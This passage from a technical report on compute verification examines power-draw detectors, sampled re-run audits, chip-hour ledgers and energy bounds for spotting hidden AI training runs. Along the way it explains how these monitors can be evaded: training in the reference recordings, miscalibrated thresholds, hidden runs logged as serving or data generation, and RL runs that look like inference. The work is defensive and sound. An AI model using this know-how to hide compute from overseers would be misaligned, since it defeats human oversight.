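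The experiment was also small. It ran on one chip, with a model about 6,000 times smaller than a trillion-weight model. The margin was thin, as the lowest score for any window of shared training was 0.658 and the threshold was 0.629. None of the disguises adapted to the detector, and they did not include LoRA diluted with inference, which was the hardest for Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors to catch.

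### When the reference is wrong

The method depends on good reference recordings. Some define what the detector counts as normal, and others set the threshold. Kimpson altered both sets to see what would go wrong.

Leaving a permitted kind of work out of both sets caused an obvious failure. When the reference contained only text generation, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A monitor like that is useless, but the checker can see from the constant alarms that it needs fixing.

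The monitor failed silently when Kimpson used idle recordings to set the threshold but not to fit the detector. Idle windows scored so high that they pushed the threshold to 0.786, above the scores for training, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. An honest company could make the same mistake if a software update set off constant alarms and staff recalibrated the threshold to stop them without refitting the detector.

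Training in the reference recordings has a similar effect. Adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the threshold cut detection of one of the shared runs from 100% to zero. When training made up 7% of the recordings the detector learned from, the detector no longer flagged full fine-tuning, although it still caught LoRA. Neither case produced extra alarms on permitted work that would have revealed the problem. A checker therefore has to be sure that nobody trains during the reference recordings, which depends on who makes them.

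A checker can test a monitor by running known training on a chip and seeing whether the monitor raises an alarm. This test would expose the monitor with the misplaced idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of windows of undisguised training. The monitor with training in its threshold set would pass, because it still flagged over 99% of undisguised training, even though it missed the shared run entirely. Passing shows only that a monitor can detect training like that used in the test. The checker should therefore also use training mixed with permitted work, so examples of disguises are still useful for testing the detector even though it doesn't need them to learn.

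### Re-running a sample of the work

A chip's current can show that the chip is doing the right kind of work, but not that it is processing the recorded requests. For inference, a checker can test this directly by rerunning the declared model on the recorded input and comparing the new output with the original. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes capturing evidence of all the work and later auditing random samples of it. The design is for rival states, so much of it keeps the operator's data secret from the inspectors. A company checking its own machines can leave out most of those protections.

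The check still needs a log that nobody can rewrite without detection. As the machines work, the company saves their inputs and outputs and computes a hash of each batch of records. A hash is a short number calculated from the data, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. If someone outside the project keeps the hashes, its members can't later change the records without creating a mismatch.

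The people running the job must also not know in advance which records the checker will choose. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, solve this problem for a market in which strangers rent out their chips. A fixed formula selects the records to check using a random number that is published only after the log has closed. Anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the auditors didn't choose a convenient sample.

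If a chosen record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the job fails the check. If the record is intact but the re-run gives a different output, the cause might be a false entry, a wrongly recorded setting or a hardware fault, and someone has to investigate.

Storage is affordable. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that 100,000 chips generating 2,000 tokens a second each would produce 1,260 petabytes in a year. Hard drives for that would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate assumes 200 bytes per token, most of which is formatting. The text alone, at four bytes per token, would take about 25 petabytes.

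Their device records traffic where it enters and leaves the data centre, but synthetic data and test results may never leave. Cankaya's overview suggests that, for inference, the boundary where traffic is recorded could enclose as few as several hundred chips. Everything that crossed it would have to match a declared request or some other recorded transfer. Gradients passing between groups of chips that the company had recorded as serving customers would not match either one.

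Suppose that a fraction *f* of the records is false and the checker re-runs *k* of them, drawn at random from a much larger log. Each draw has a probability of 1 − *f* of being genuine, so all *k* are genuine with a probability of (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

| Records re-run | 0.1% of records false | 1% false | 6% false |
|---|---|---|---|
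| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 95.5% |
| 300 | 25.9% | 95.1% | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

The size of the log makes no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample. If 6% of the records were false, roughly the share that a 100,000-chip run would take up in the largest fleet of 2025, re-running 50 records would probably expose the run. But the checker has to give every chip-hour an equal chance of being drawn. If the checker drew individual requests instead, and the hidden run appeared in the log as a few very long jobs, false records could be a tiny share of those requests.

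Re-running also takes little compute. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) calculates that checking 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, takes about 3.8×10^18 FLOP. One chip running at 4×10^14 FLOP per second could do that in less than three hours. By the formula, this sample has a 96% chance of exposing a log in which one record in a thousand is false.

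That percentage assumes 3,200 independent draws, but the texts come from only 50 batches of 64. A machine that was really training would probably have falsified whole batches, so the 50 batches would count as only 50 draws. If one record in a thousand were false, the chance of catching any would then fall to 4.9%. The checker could avoid this by choosing one text from each of 3,200 batches. Even re-running all 3,200 batches in full would take a single chip only about a week.

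The formula also assumes that a re-run exposes every false record and never flags a genuine one. If one record in a thousand is false and 1% of honest re-runs fail to match, 3,000 checks would produce about 30 false alarms and three real discoveries. Lin and Zhang derive a limit on false alarms for their market, where anyone who fails an audit loses their unpaid earnings. If honest participants will accept losing 1% of their income to mistaken verdicts, and audits catch 90% of the cheating they examine, spot checks can work only if they wrongly flag at most 0.9% of honest jobs. A company checking its own machines imposes no such penalty, but it also needs honest re-runs to match nearly every time.

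### Small differences between honest runs

The same prompt often produces different text on a second run, even when the software makes the same random choices. Chips round the result of each addition, so adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order often depends on how many requests the chip is processing together. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and therefore the text that follows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers.

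Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates such differences. The checker feeds the whole recorded answer into a trusted copy of the model and computes which token that copy would have chosen at each position, given the preceding recorded text and the same random seed. One mismatch therefore doesn't affect later comparisons. Over 98% of tokens matched between honest runs. Checking a finished text this way is also three to five times faster than generating it, or up to ten times faster according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

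With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the declared model from a copy compressed to 4 bits. This matters for hidden training because a compressed copy could answer the requests in less computing time and leave the rest for something else. The method detected a wrong random seed about as easily. Small changes were harder to detect when the test accepted differences between several kinds of chip as honest variation. For one of the three models, the standard version of the test could then no longer detect a slight increase in the randomness of the output. But a log entry with no real inference behind it should differ from the re-run much more than an entry with such a small change.

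Comparing the model's internal values instead of its tokens revealed the 4-bit copy after two tokens. However, this comparison shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that the model generated it. Someone could fill a log with text from elsewhere and run it through the model, which takes less compute than generating text. The token comparison prevents this because each token has to be one that the model would have chosen with that seed.

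Cankaya argues that a checker need not tolerate any differences. In tests with standard serving software, repeated runs matched to the last bit when five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the model was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per forward pass. A few compressed models could not be reproduced exactly because their software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that matched, bit for bit, the results several Nvidia chips gave for parts of a small model. A checker might therefore not need the same chips as the original job.

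Developers can also write software whose results don't depend on batch size. Cankaya puts the loss of throughput in Thinking Machines' early version at about 20%, while *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives 61.5%. The loss has since fallen. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead for such software covering both training and inference, and *Detent* (2026) describes serving at close to normal speed.

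Software whose results don't depend on batch size makes the log simpler, but undeclared requests added to a batch then leave no trace in the declared outputs. With ordinary software, such requests often change the last digits of those outputs, so an exact re-run could reveal them.

Cankaya tested only inference. The backward pass in training more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, so work recorded as research experiments would be harder to re-run exactly. DeepSeek's software suggests that a developer could make training repeatable too, but none of these studies re-ran training to look for a hidden run.

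Even an exact match proves only that the declared work took place, because the chip could have done other work too. A power meter alone can't prove that the declared work took place, so *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* relies on checks of this kind for its limit on hidden computing.

### Keeping up with weekly changes

A reference is harder to maintain at a company that changes its models or serving software every week. Kimpson's recordings of text generation were stable over five days, and the detector flagged only 5 of 850 windows. But the model never changed, and the reference included recordings from several days. With a reference of about four minutes from a single day, the detector flagged 29% of text generation from other days. If a good reference takes several days to record, a weekly update could make it obsolete soon after it was finished. A company serving many models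 under varying demand would also need recordings of each, and Kimpson did not test how quickly that work would grow.

It is hard to predict which updates matter. When Cankaya moved from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, the model's internal values changed by 1 to 5%. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the same type of chip. These are changes in numerical results, and the updates may affect electrical current differently.

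Re-running works better when models and software change, because the checker can use the versions named in the record. The company only has to keep the old versions. Saving an 8-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model every week would take 52 TB a year, less than four full training checkpoints of a model that size.

The current signature is better suited to work that rarely changes. Customer serving may change every week, but a job that generates synthetic data with one model for a month needs only one reference. Idle chips should also need few updates. When new serving software sets off alarms, the checker could recompute some of its outputs, but a match wouldn't rule out training on the same chips. Before accepting a new reference, the checker would have to record the new version on a machine where nothing else was running.

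## Accounting for all the compute

An exact re-run proves that a job produced its recorded output, but the job may have needed only half the machines recorded for it. A checker can look for this surplus by keeping a ledger of chip-hours, which lists every accelerator the company has and matches its hours to declared work. The checker then counts the chip-hours that match no declared work and judges whether each job's output justifies the chip-hours assigned to it.

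This approach subtracts declared and verified work from the most the chips could have done. As Scher and Thiergart explain, if almost nothing is left over, there isn't enough compute for a large training run. The checker doesn't need to know what the leftover chips were doing because, as Heim and colleagues point out, the total leftover compute is an upper limit on the size of any single unknown job.

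Companies already collect much of the data. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) describes how Google measures the share of its fleet's chip-time allocated to jobs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers add up each customer's computing and compare the total with the accelerator-hours on the bill. A company's internal projects may have no bill, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that electricity meters on each server could count the hours its chips were active.

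### One day of serving

In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of its own service, which the cloud company Atlas Cloud has reprinted. The service used an average of 226.75 nodes with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, or 43,536 chip-hours over the day. It received 608 billion tokens of prompts and generated 168 billion tokens of answers. For 342 billion of the prompt tokens, it reused a stored KV cache, so the chips processed only the other 266 billion. Including the answers, the chips processed or generated 434 billion tokens.

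DeepSeek's models use 37 billion weights per token, so each token takes about 74 billion operations by the 2*N* rule, and the day's work required about 3.2×10^22 FLOP. To convert this into chip-hours, a checker needs the chip's peak rate, about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and its utilisation, which is the share of that peak rate used for operations the model requires. Utilisation can be low even when the chip is constantly busy.

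chip-hours = operations required / (peak rate × utilisation × 3,600)

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours to expect | Share of DeepSeek's 43,536 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22,300 | 51% |
| 30% | 29,700 | 68% |
| 20% | 44,600 | 102% |
| 10% | 89,200 | 205% |

DeepSeek's actual utilisation was about 20%. A checker who expected 40% would have found nearly half the chip-hours unexplained, although nothing was wrong. If the checker had accepted 10% instead, they would have approved an entry with twice as many chip-hours, half of which could have been used for any other work.

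Utilisation is low mainly because generating text leaves the arithmetic units waiting for data. In an example based on a DeepSeek model, *Think Before You Grid-Search* puts text generation at about 11 operations for each byte the chip reads from memory, compared with about a thousand for processing prompts. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modelling AI hardware, assumes utilisation of 30 to 45% for large training runs and below 10% for text generation limited by memory speed.

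The checker can get a better estimate by treating prompt processing and answer generation separately. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, each of DeepSeek's chips processes 4,026 uncached prompt tokens per second or generates 1,850 tokens per second. These rates correspond to utilisation of about 30% and 14%. At these rates, the day's prompts would take 18,350 chip-hours and its answers 25,230, for a total within 0.1% of the actual figure. The rates probably come from the same DeepSeek disclosure as the token counts, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because an operator who supplies both the output and the expected rate can make any entry balance.

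Small bookkeeping choices can also overstate how much compute a service used. If DeepSeek had counted cached tokens as newly processed ones, it could have attributed another 23,600 chip-hours to the service, the equivalent of nearly 1,000 chips running all day. The service used 278 nodes at its busiest, but DeepSeek moved some of them to research and training at night. Recording all 278 for the full 24 hours would have added 9,840 chip-hours that the service never used. The ledger therefore has to track each machine's use by the hour.

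### How utilisation becomes room to hide

The chip-hours a service needs depend on how fast customers get their answers, even with the same model and the same chip. A chip that serves many customers at once produces more tokens in total, but each customer waits longer. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, measured this trade-off with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

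| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Chip-hours per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,388 | 200 |
| 50 | 982 | 283 |
| 75 | 647 | 429 |
| 100 | 249 | 1,116 |

Suppose a company recorded 100,000 of these chips as serving customers, with each customer getting 100 tokens per second. If each customer really got 50, about 25,000 chips could handle the same traffic, and 75,000 would be free. The ledger should therefore include the promised speed, and the checker should test it by timing the answers, which anyone can do from outside.

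A checker should expect much higher output per chip when no customer is waiting. On the H200, SemiAnalysis measured a peak of 2,965 tokens per second per chip, three times the rate when each user receives 50 tokens per second. On the newer B300, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports a peak of 15,868, nine times the 1,779 it gives for that same user speed. It would therefore be suspicious if records showed bulk data generation running at the per-chip rates of a fast chat service.

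Expected rates also go out of date quickly. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked a new DeepSeek model for six weeks after its release. On Nvidia's B200, better software raised output from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt. If a ledger still used the original rate by then, about 40% of the chip-hours it allowed would be surplus. On AMD's MI355X, where the model barely worked at first, output rose more than a hundredfold in about a month.

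Baker and colleagues list modelling a job's best achievable utilisation as an open research problem. The task is easier for a company than for an outside inspector, because the company can replay a sample of real traffic on a few machines with its current software and measure the rate directly. Someone independent of the serving team would have to run the test, since a badly tuned system would make the traffic seem to need more chips than it does.

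Output can also be low for innocent reasons. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, studied about 1,000 little-used model services at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The services occupied about 4,000 chips, of which about 3,000 handled no customer requests. Ant kept those services running in case it needed to return to an older version or run later tests. Another 1,100 chips that did have traffic were idle 47.8% of the time, counting a gap only once it had lasted a minute. Because the study selected little-used services, a whole fleet would look busier. But a checker who treated every unproductive serving entry as suspicious would still have had to investigate thousands of chips at Ant alone.

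Entries for declared training have the same problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% for a model's main training on B300 chips, or 18% once slow periods after restarts are included. A later stage with longer texts had a median of 13.7%. If a team achieved 40% but a checker accepted its claim of 18%, then 55% of the chip-hours in the entry would be surplus. Repeating part of the forward pass also adds operations that the formula leaves out. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared as 10^25 FLOP takes 1.5×10^25.

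One of Baker and colleagues' three methods deals with this by assuming that all declared work ran efficiently. Any chip-hours beyond what an efficient operator would need count as unexplained. That leaves little room for a hidden run, but it penalises honest operators with slow software, as the 40% row for DeepSeek shows. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the best results achieved in practice and helping operators reach them, perhaps with compensation. Inside a company, the same rule would also be useful because the surplus would often be waste worth fixing.

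### How small the remainder has to be

Suppose a company has one million chips and can explain 95% of its chip-hours. The remaining 5% is equivalent to 50,000 chips. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days.

| Unexplained share of a million chips | Equivalent chips | Days for 10^26 FLOP | Days for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
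| 1% | 10,000 | 289 | 2,894 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 145 | 1,447 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 58 | 579 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 | 289 |

If no run is worth continuing beyond nine months, the company would have to explain about 99% of its chip-hours to rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only about 89% to rule out one of 10^27 FLOP. The ledger is therefore much better suited to ruling out a run at the frontier of late 2026 than a smaller one.

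These percentages have to include surplus chip-hours within entries as well as chip-hours with no entry. If half of the million chips serve customers, a 10% error in their expected output is equivalent to 50,000 chips. Published serving rates vary by far more than 10%, so a ledger built on them could not rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, even if every chip-hour had an entry. A company that measured its own rates would do better, but it would still have to keep the error for those chips to about 2% to stay within the 1% limit.

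An ordinary training run could not use all of the remainder, because it needs its chips at the same time and for long periods, and idle time often comes in short gaps. In Ant's data, the median gap lasted about a minute, although gaps of more than an hour made up 59% of the idle time. A checker should therefore pay more attention to whole racks with no explained work than to the same number of chip-hours in short gaps on busy servers.

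That distinction becomes less useful if software can combine the fragments. Shi and colleagues' system puts idle services to sleep, keeps their weights in host memory and wakes them in about four seconds, compared with more than four minutes for a full restart. They estimate that, with a single simple rule, it could lend out up to 38% of the time on the 1,100 chips. Such a system makes idle chips available for other work and records who borrowed them and when, so the company would have less idle time to explain but more entries to check.

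### Energy as a check on the total

A company could try measuring energy instead of estimating utilisation, since every operation uses some energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham assumed an accurate power meter and derived a formula for *β*, the largest amount of hidden computing that the energy record cannot rule out. They express *β* as a fraction of the operations that the chip could have done in the same period at its peak rate, using the number format of the declared work.

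Two limits apply to hidden work. It has to fit within the energy that the declared work could plausibly have used, and within the time that the declared work left free. *β* is the smaller of the two:

*β* = min { [*h*(*a* − *b*) + *e*] / *c* , (1 − *h*)*γ* }

The terms, with the values for declared 16-bit work on an Nvidia A100, are:

- *h*: the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses
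- *a* and *b*: the most and the least energy that a declared operation can take, 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule)
- *e*: the uncertainty about energy that goes to overheads such as idle power, about 0.13 picojoules per operation of capacity
- *c*: the least energy that a hidden operation can take, 0.51 picojoules
- *γ*: the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one, which is 2 for 8-bit integers

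The first limit exists because a checker has to accept any total that an honest job could have produced. If the declared operations took 1.10 picojoules each but could have taken 2.19, hidden work can use the difference. More declared work makes more energy available in this way but leaves less time for hidden work. The worst case is when the declared work uses 42% of capacity, at which point both limits equal 1.16. If it used the full capacity, *β* would be zero.

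Energy alone is a weak limit because the energy used per operation varies widely. Kimpson and colleagues measured it for matrix multiplications in five number formats, with values ranging from all zeros to patterns that flip every bit. The most energy-intensive combination used about 25 times as much energy per operation as the least. Most of that difference came from the format, which the figure of 1.16 assumes the checker has already confirmed for the declared work. The values alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of nearly two.

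The formula assumes the worst for every term at once. To measure how much computation could be hidden on a real chip, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs with the same declared work and matching total energy, where one job in each pair also ran hidden operations. The most they hid was 41% of capacity, alongside declared work that used about 22%. For that much declared work, the formula allows 72% to be hidden. The real worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

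Further checks and assumptions reduce the upper figure. Each row of this table includes those above it:

| What the checker knows or assumes | *β* |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two measured language-model layers | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and had its data loaded throughout | 0.059 |

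Re-running the declared work helps most in absolute terms because it replaces the range from 1.10 to 2.19 with a measured value for the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues assume a remaining error of 0.05 picojoules. Their measurements on four chips of the same model differed by only 2 to 3%, but they did not test other models. The checker also needs the chip's clock speed, which affects its voltage and so the energy each operation uses. Without it, *β* stays at about 1 even after a re-run. No outside inspector can yet verify the clock speed reliably. A company could set a fixed clock speed by policy, but someone would have to make sure the people running the job couldn't change it.

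The third row assumes that the hidden work does something useful. Multiplying zeros uses the least energy per operation but achieves nothing, so Kimpson and colleagues measured layers of a small language model processing real text. These layers used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, five times the previous minimum. The last row excludes the low idle power of a cold chip, which reduces the uncertainty about overheads from 41 to 31 watts.

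The 0.059 figure probably does not apply to hidden training. The measured layers ran mostly in 8-bit integers and only processed text, without a backward pass or an optimiser step. Training consists mostly of large 16-bit multiplications, which never took more than 2.19 picojoules per operation in the same study. A hidden training run might therefore use less energy per operation than the assumed minimum. Kimpson and colleagues also calculated *β* for hidden work in 16-bit arithmetic without that assumption, and got 0.66, or 0.23 with a re-run. These figures seem safer for training, although they don't cover the 8-bit floating-point training that newer chips allow.

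The certainty of the bound also depends on the type of declared work. All the measurements of resource use for declared work come from multiplications that keep the arithmetic units busy. For these, the location of the data in memory changed resource use by only 4%. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect when memory speed limits the work, as it does in text generation. The bound is therefore least certain for customer serving, one of the entries a company would most want to check.

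Even a fraction as small as 0.059 adds up to a lot of computing across a large fleet. If that fraction of capacity were hidden on each of a million chips with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, the total would be 5.9×10^19 operations per second, enough for 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days. This is a rough upper limit, since Kimpson and colleagues have no version of the formula for a whole facility, and a real run would not reach peak speed in the gaps between other jobs. But this limit is about three times the capacity of the 50,000 unexplained chips, so an energy record would not replace a careful count of chip-hours.

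### Using the ledger with a classifier

A ledger that explained 99% of the chip-hours on a million chips would rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP however it was disguised, which no classifier can do. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected only 43% of one unfamiliar type of disguised training, and when it raises no alarm, the checker still doesn't know how much work the chips did.

A classifier can, however, help to identify what chips are doing when the ledger doesn't account for them. Fifty thousand chips with no recorded output might be idle, under repair or training a model, and the ledger doesn't distinguish between these cases. The power tracker that Kimpson and colleagues designed could help to do so, because it needs no estimate of utilisation. It could also flag training that was recorded as serving, even if the size of the entry looked reasonable.

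The ledger would in turn reduce the classifier's false alarms by showing which chips to test. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06%, testing only the 50,000 unexplained chips instead of all one million would cut false alarms in each 30-second window from about 30,600 to 1,530.

Baker and colleagues propose combining the methods more closely by counting a chip-hour as explained only if its power draw or network traffic matches what the declared job should produce. An operator might defeat this by compressing the declared job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its pattern, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether that is possible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more direct method, in which a secure processor attached to each chip would issue a receipt recording what data the chip processed and how. The proposal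 leaves open how to stop an operator from bringing in the results of undeclared computing disguised as ordinary training data.

A classifier would rightly label research experiments as training. They are also hard to check with a ledger, because they produce no customer tokens to compare with their chip-hours.

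## Synthetic data, evaluation sweeps and reinforcement learning

Generating synthetic data, testing models and producing rollouts for reinforcement learning all leave text that a checker can compare with the chip-hours used. But all three can also be part of building a new model. A company could therefore record accurately what its chips are doing and still omit the project the work is for.

### Synthetic data

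A job that generates synthetic data is ordinary inference, except that its output goes to storage instead of to users. If someone recorded a pretraining run (the long initial training of a new model) as synthetic data generation, the optimiser state, gradient traffic and full checkpoints should contradict that record, as should the lack of generated text in storage. Scher and Thiergart warn that low-precision arithmetic doesn't reliably indicate inference, because developers also train large models in 8-bit formats.

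A large entry for synthetic data isn't suspicious in itself. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) added up the computing behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Generating synthetic data took about 4.9 million chip-hours, compared with 1.5 million for the final training runs. The data jobs ran on older chips that each drew about a third as much power as those used for the final runs, but they still used slightly more energy in total.

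Simple arithmetic also suggests that generating data can take about as many chip-hours as training. If a model wrote all the training text for another model of the same size, generating the text would take a third as many operations as training on it. At the utilisation rates used earlier, 14% for generating text and 40% for training, it would take about 95% as many chip-hours. Bulk generation can be more efficient than that, but a job that occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks could still be genuine data generation.

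A genuine synthetic data job can produce text for a hidden training run elsewhere. The Olmo 3 developers generated their data on one supercomputer and trained on a different cluster, so moving text between sites is normal. No measurement of the machines that generated the text would reveal what it was for.

A checker would instead have to trace the generated text to the runs that trained on it. Reflection, an AI company that trained an open model called Beam, prepared its training text in advance and copied it to storage beside the training cluster, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The files record the source of each stretch of text. Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens would take up about 95 TB at four bytes each, so a copy of that size should be easy to find in storage logs. If a company kept such records for all its training data, a checker could list which runs had used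 the output of each data job. The checker could then ask about any large dataset that no declared run had read, although developers also generate plenty of text that they never use.

The checker should also ask which model generated the text. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference. This rule would expose a secret model generating training data for its successor, but not a well-known model generating data for a secret one.

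### Evaluation sweeps

Evaluation sweeps are also bulk inference, and their regular batches can cause false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues warn that sweeps and servers that only process prompts may falsely trigger their facility meter, but they did not measure how often.

An evaluation sweep is most likely to look like training when one scheduler releases each batch to every copy of the model at the same moment, because the copies then work in step. When copies work independently, their fluctuations mostly cancel out.

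A company could also use this to investigate an alarm, by asking the evaluation team to stagger the batches. The rhythm should then fade with almost no loss of speed, because no copy needs results from another. The copies in an ordinary training run must wait for one another at every step, so staggering them would slow the run. Nobody appears to have tried this test, but it would take little effort, and the checker could repeat it whenever a sweep caused an alarm.

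A large hidden training run would be hard to pass off as evaluation because most tests use little compute. At one stage of Beam's training, Reflection tested every tenth checkpoint on 600 factual questions. If each answer took 10,000 tokens, roughly the average for Olmo 3's reasoning models, the test would need about 2.8×10^17 FLOP. A single chip doing 4×10^14 operations per second could finish it in 12 minutes, or in about half an hour at the lower speeds typical of text generation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much compute as more than 350 million of these tests. Some evaluations are much larger, especially those in which a model works on a software project for hours, but even a test a thousand times as large would have to be run more than 350,000 times to use that much compute.

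Evaluation sweeps can also expose a hidden run, because each test of a model in training loads a new checkpoint. A checker could compare a fingerprint of each checkpoint's weights with the company's register of models. A series of checkpoints from an unregistered model would suggest that someone was training it, even if the checker couldn't see the training machines.

Some of this testing involves human raters. Every two weeks, Reflection collected ratings of answers from its latest checkpoints and comparable outside models. Each round covered 200 to 300 prompts, and five people judged each pair of answers. The raters might not know which model they were judging, but someone has to order and pay for their work.

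A secret project could test its model less often, or only on its own machines. It would then have less warning of a failing run, and its results would be harder to compare with those of the company's other models. A lack of suspicious evaluations is therefore weak evidence against a hidden run.

### Inside a reinforcement learning run

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Unlike in pretraining, which uses existing text, the model generates much of its own training data during training. This requires a lot of inference, which developers increasingly run on separate machines.

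Beam's system is a large recent example. One group of machines runs the current model to produce rollouts. In a programming task, for instance, the model reads the problem, writes code, runs it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and tries again after seeing the result. Automatic checks then score the rollouts. For some tasks, a second model with fixed weights reviews the rollouts that passed and can reject them.

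A control program collects the scored rollouts into batches and sends them to a second group of machines, the trainer. The trainer runs the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimiser step to make successful behaviour more likely. The generating machines then fetch the new weights directly from the trainer's memory and continue generating with them.

The two groups work at the same time. Each generating machine pauses briefly to load new weights, but they don't all have to stop at once. A long rollout can begin under one version of the model and end under another, so Reflection records which version generated each token.

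Other developers use similar designs. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small group of training servers and a larger group of generating servers, with scoring software that can run on a different cluster. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes software for this kind of training whose fully asynchronous mode will not start if generation and training share chips.

Some systems use the same chips for generation and training in turn, so a physical test can catch the training phase on any of them. In a system that uses separate groups of chips for the two tasks, most of the chips would show only inference whenever they were tested.

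### How little of the run looks like training

Two technical reports give the size of each group of machines. The last column below adjusts for the time Olmo 3's training machines spent waiting for rollouts.

| Model | Training machines | Generating machines | Training share of machines | Training share after waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 1,920 chips | 8,576 chips | 18% | Not reported |
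| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 8 servers | 20 servers | 29% | 7% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 2 servers | 7 servers | 22% | 6% |

The Beam figures are for the largest configuration that Reflection used. Over the whole campaign, Reflection had between 3.9 and 5.4 generating chips for every training chip. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the training machines for its larger model were idle 75% of the time, and those for its smaller model were similarly underused. It also reports that generation took about five times as much computing as training for the larger model and 14 times as much for the smaller one. Multiplying the number of machines by the share of time they were busy also gives 14 for the smaller model, but it gives ten for the larger one instead of five, so the 7% in the table may be too low.

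Energy measurements support the same conclusion. Morrison and colleagues attribute 87% of the energy in the final stages of the larger reasoning model's training to generating rollouts, which they describe as functionally identical to running a large inference service. The generating chips drew about 600 watts each, while the training chips drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent so much time waiting. A checker who looked for training on the chips drawing the most power would therefore find the ones generating rollouts instead.

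Reinforcement learning is also no longer a small addition to pretraining. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million chip-hours. Its main reinforcement learning campaign used about 10,500 chips for roughly four weeks, or about 7 million chip-hours. By this count, inference took up more than half of the two stages' combined chip-hours.

If a hidden reinforcement learning run used 100,000 chips for 29 days and divided them as Reflection did, about 81,700 chips would generate rollouts and 18,300 would train. If the training chips sat idle for the same share of the time as Olmo 3's, they would do the work of 4,600 chips training continuously. At 4×10^14 operations per second per chip, they would perform about 4.6×10^24 FLOP over the 29 days. A pretraining run on all 100,000 chips would do about 20 times as much visible training in the same period.

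If the company's records listed the 81,700 chips as generating synthetic data, an ideal classifier would classify them as doing inference, consistent with the records. The chips would exchange no gradients and show no shared training rhythm in their power draw. They would also have produced a plausible amount of real text for the chip-hours recorded. If the records listed the other 18,300 chips as running research experiments, the result of a test for training would be consistent with that too.

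Some alarms might still go off, but because of prompt processing, the kind of inference that detectors most easily mistake for training. Agent tasks involve a lot of it because the model repeatedly rereads a growing record of its own work. Through much of Beam's run, the machines generating text processed more new prompt tokens than they wrote, even though a cache already held over 94% of the prompt text. A company that had learned to ignore such alarms on data jobs would probably ignore them here too.

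A run like this needs a capable model to start from. If the people behind it used one of the company's existing models, they would be secretly improving a known system. If they wanted a completely new model, they would first have to pretrain it, and the tests for pretraining would apply.

### New weights in, rollouts out

The machines that generate output in a reinforcement learning run differ from those in a synthetic data job in how often their weights change and where their output goes.

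| Work | How often the weights change | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data generation | Rarely | Storage, for later use |
| Evaluation sweep | When the next checkpoint is ready | Scoring software and reports |
| Generating rollouts | Often every few minutes | A trainer that sends back new weights |

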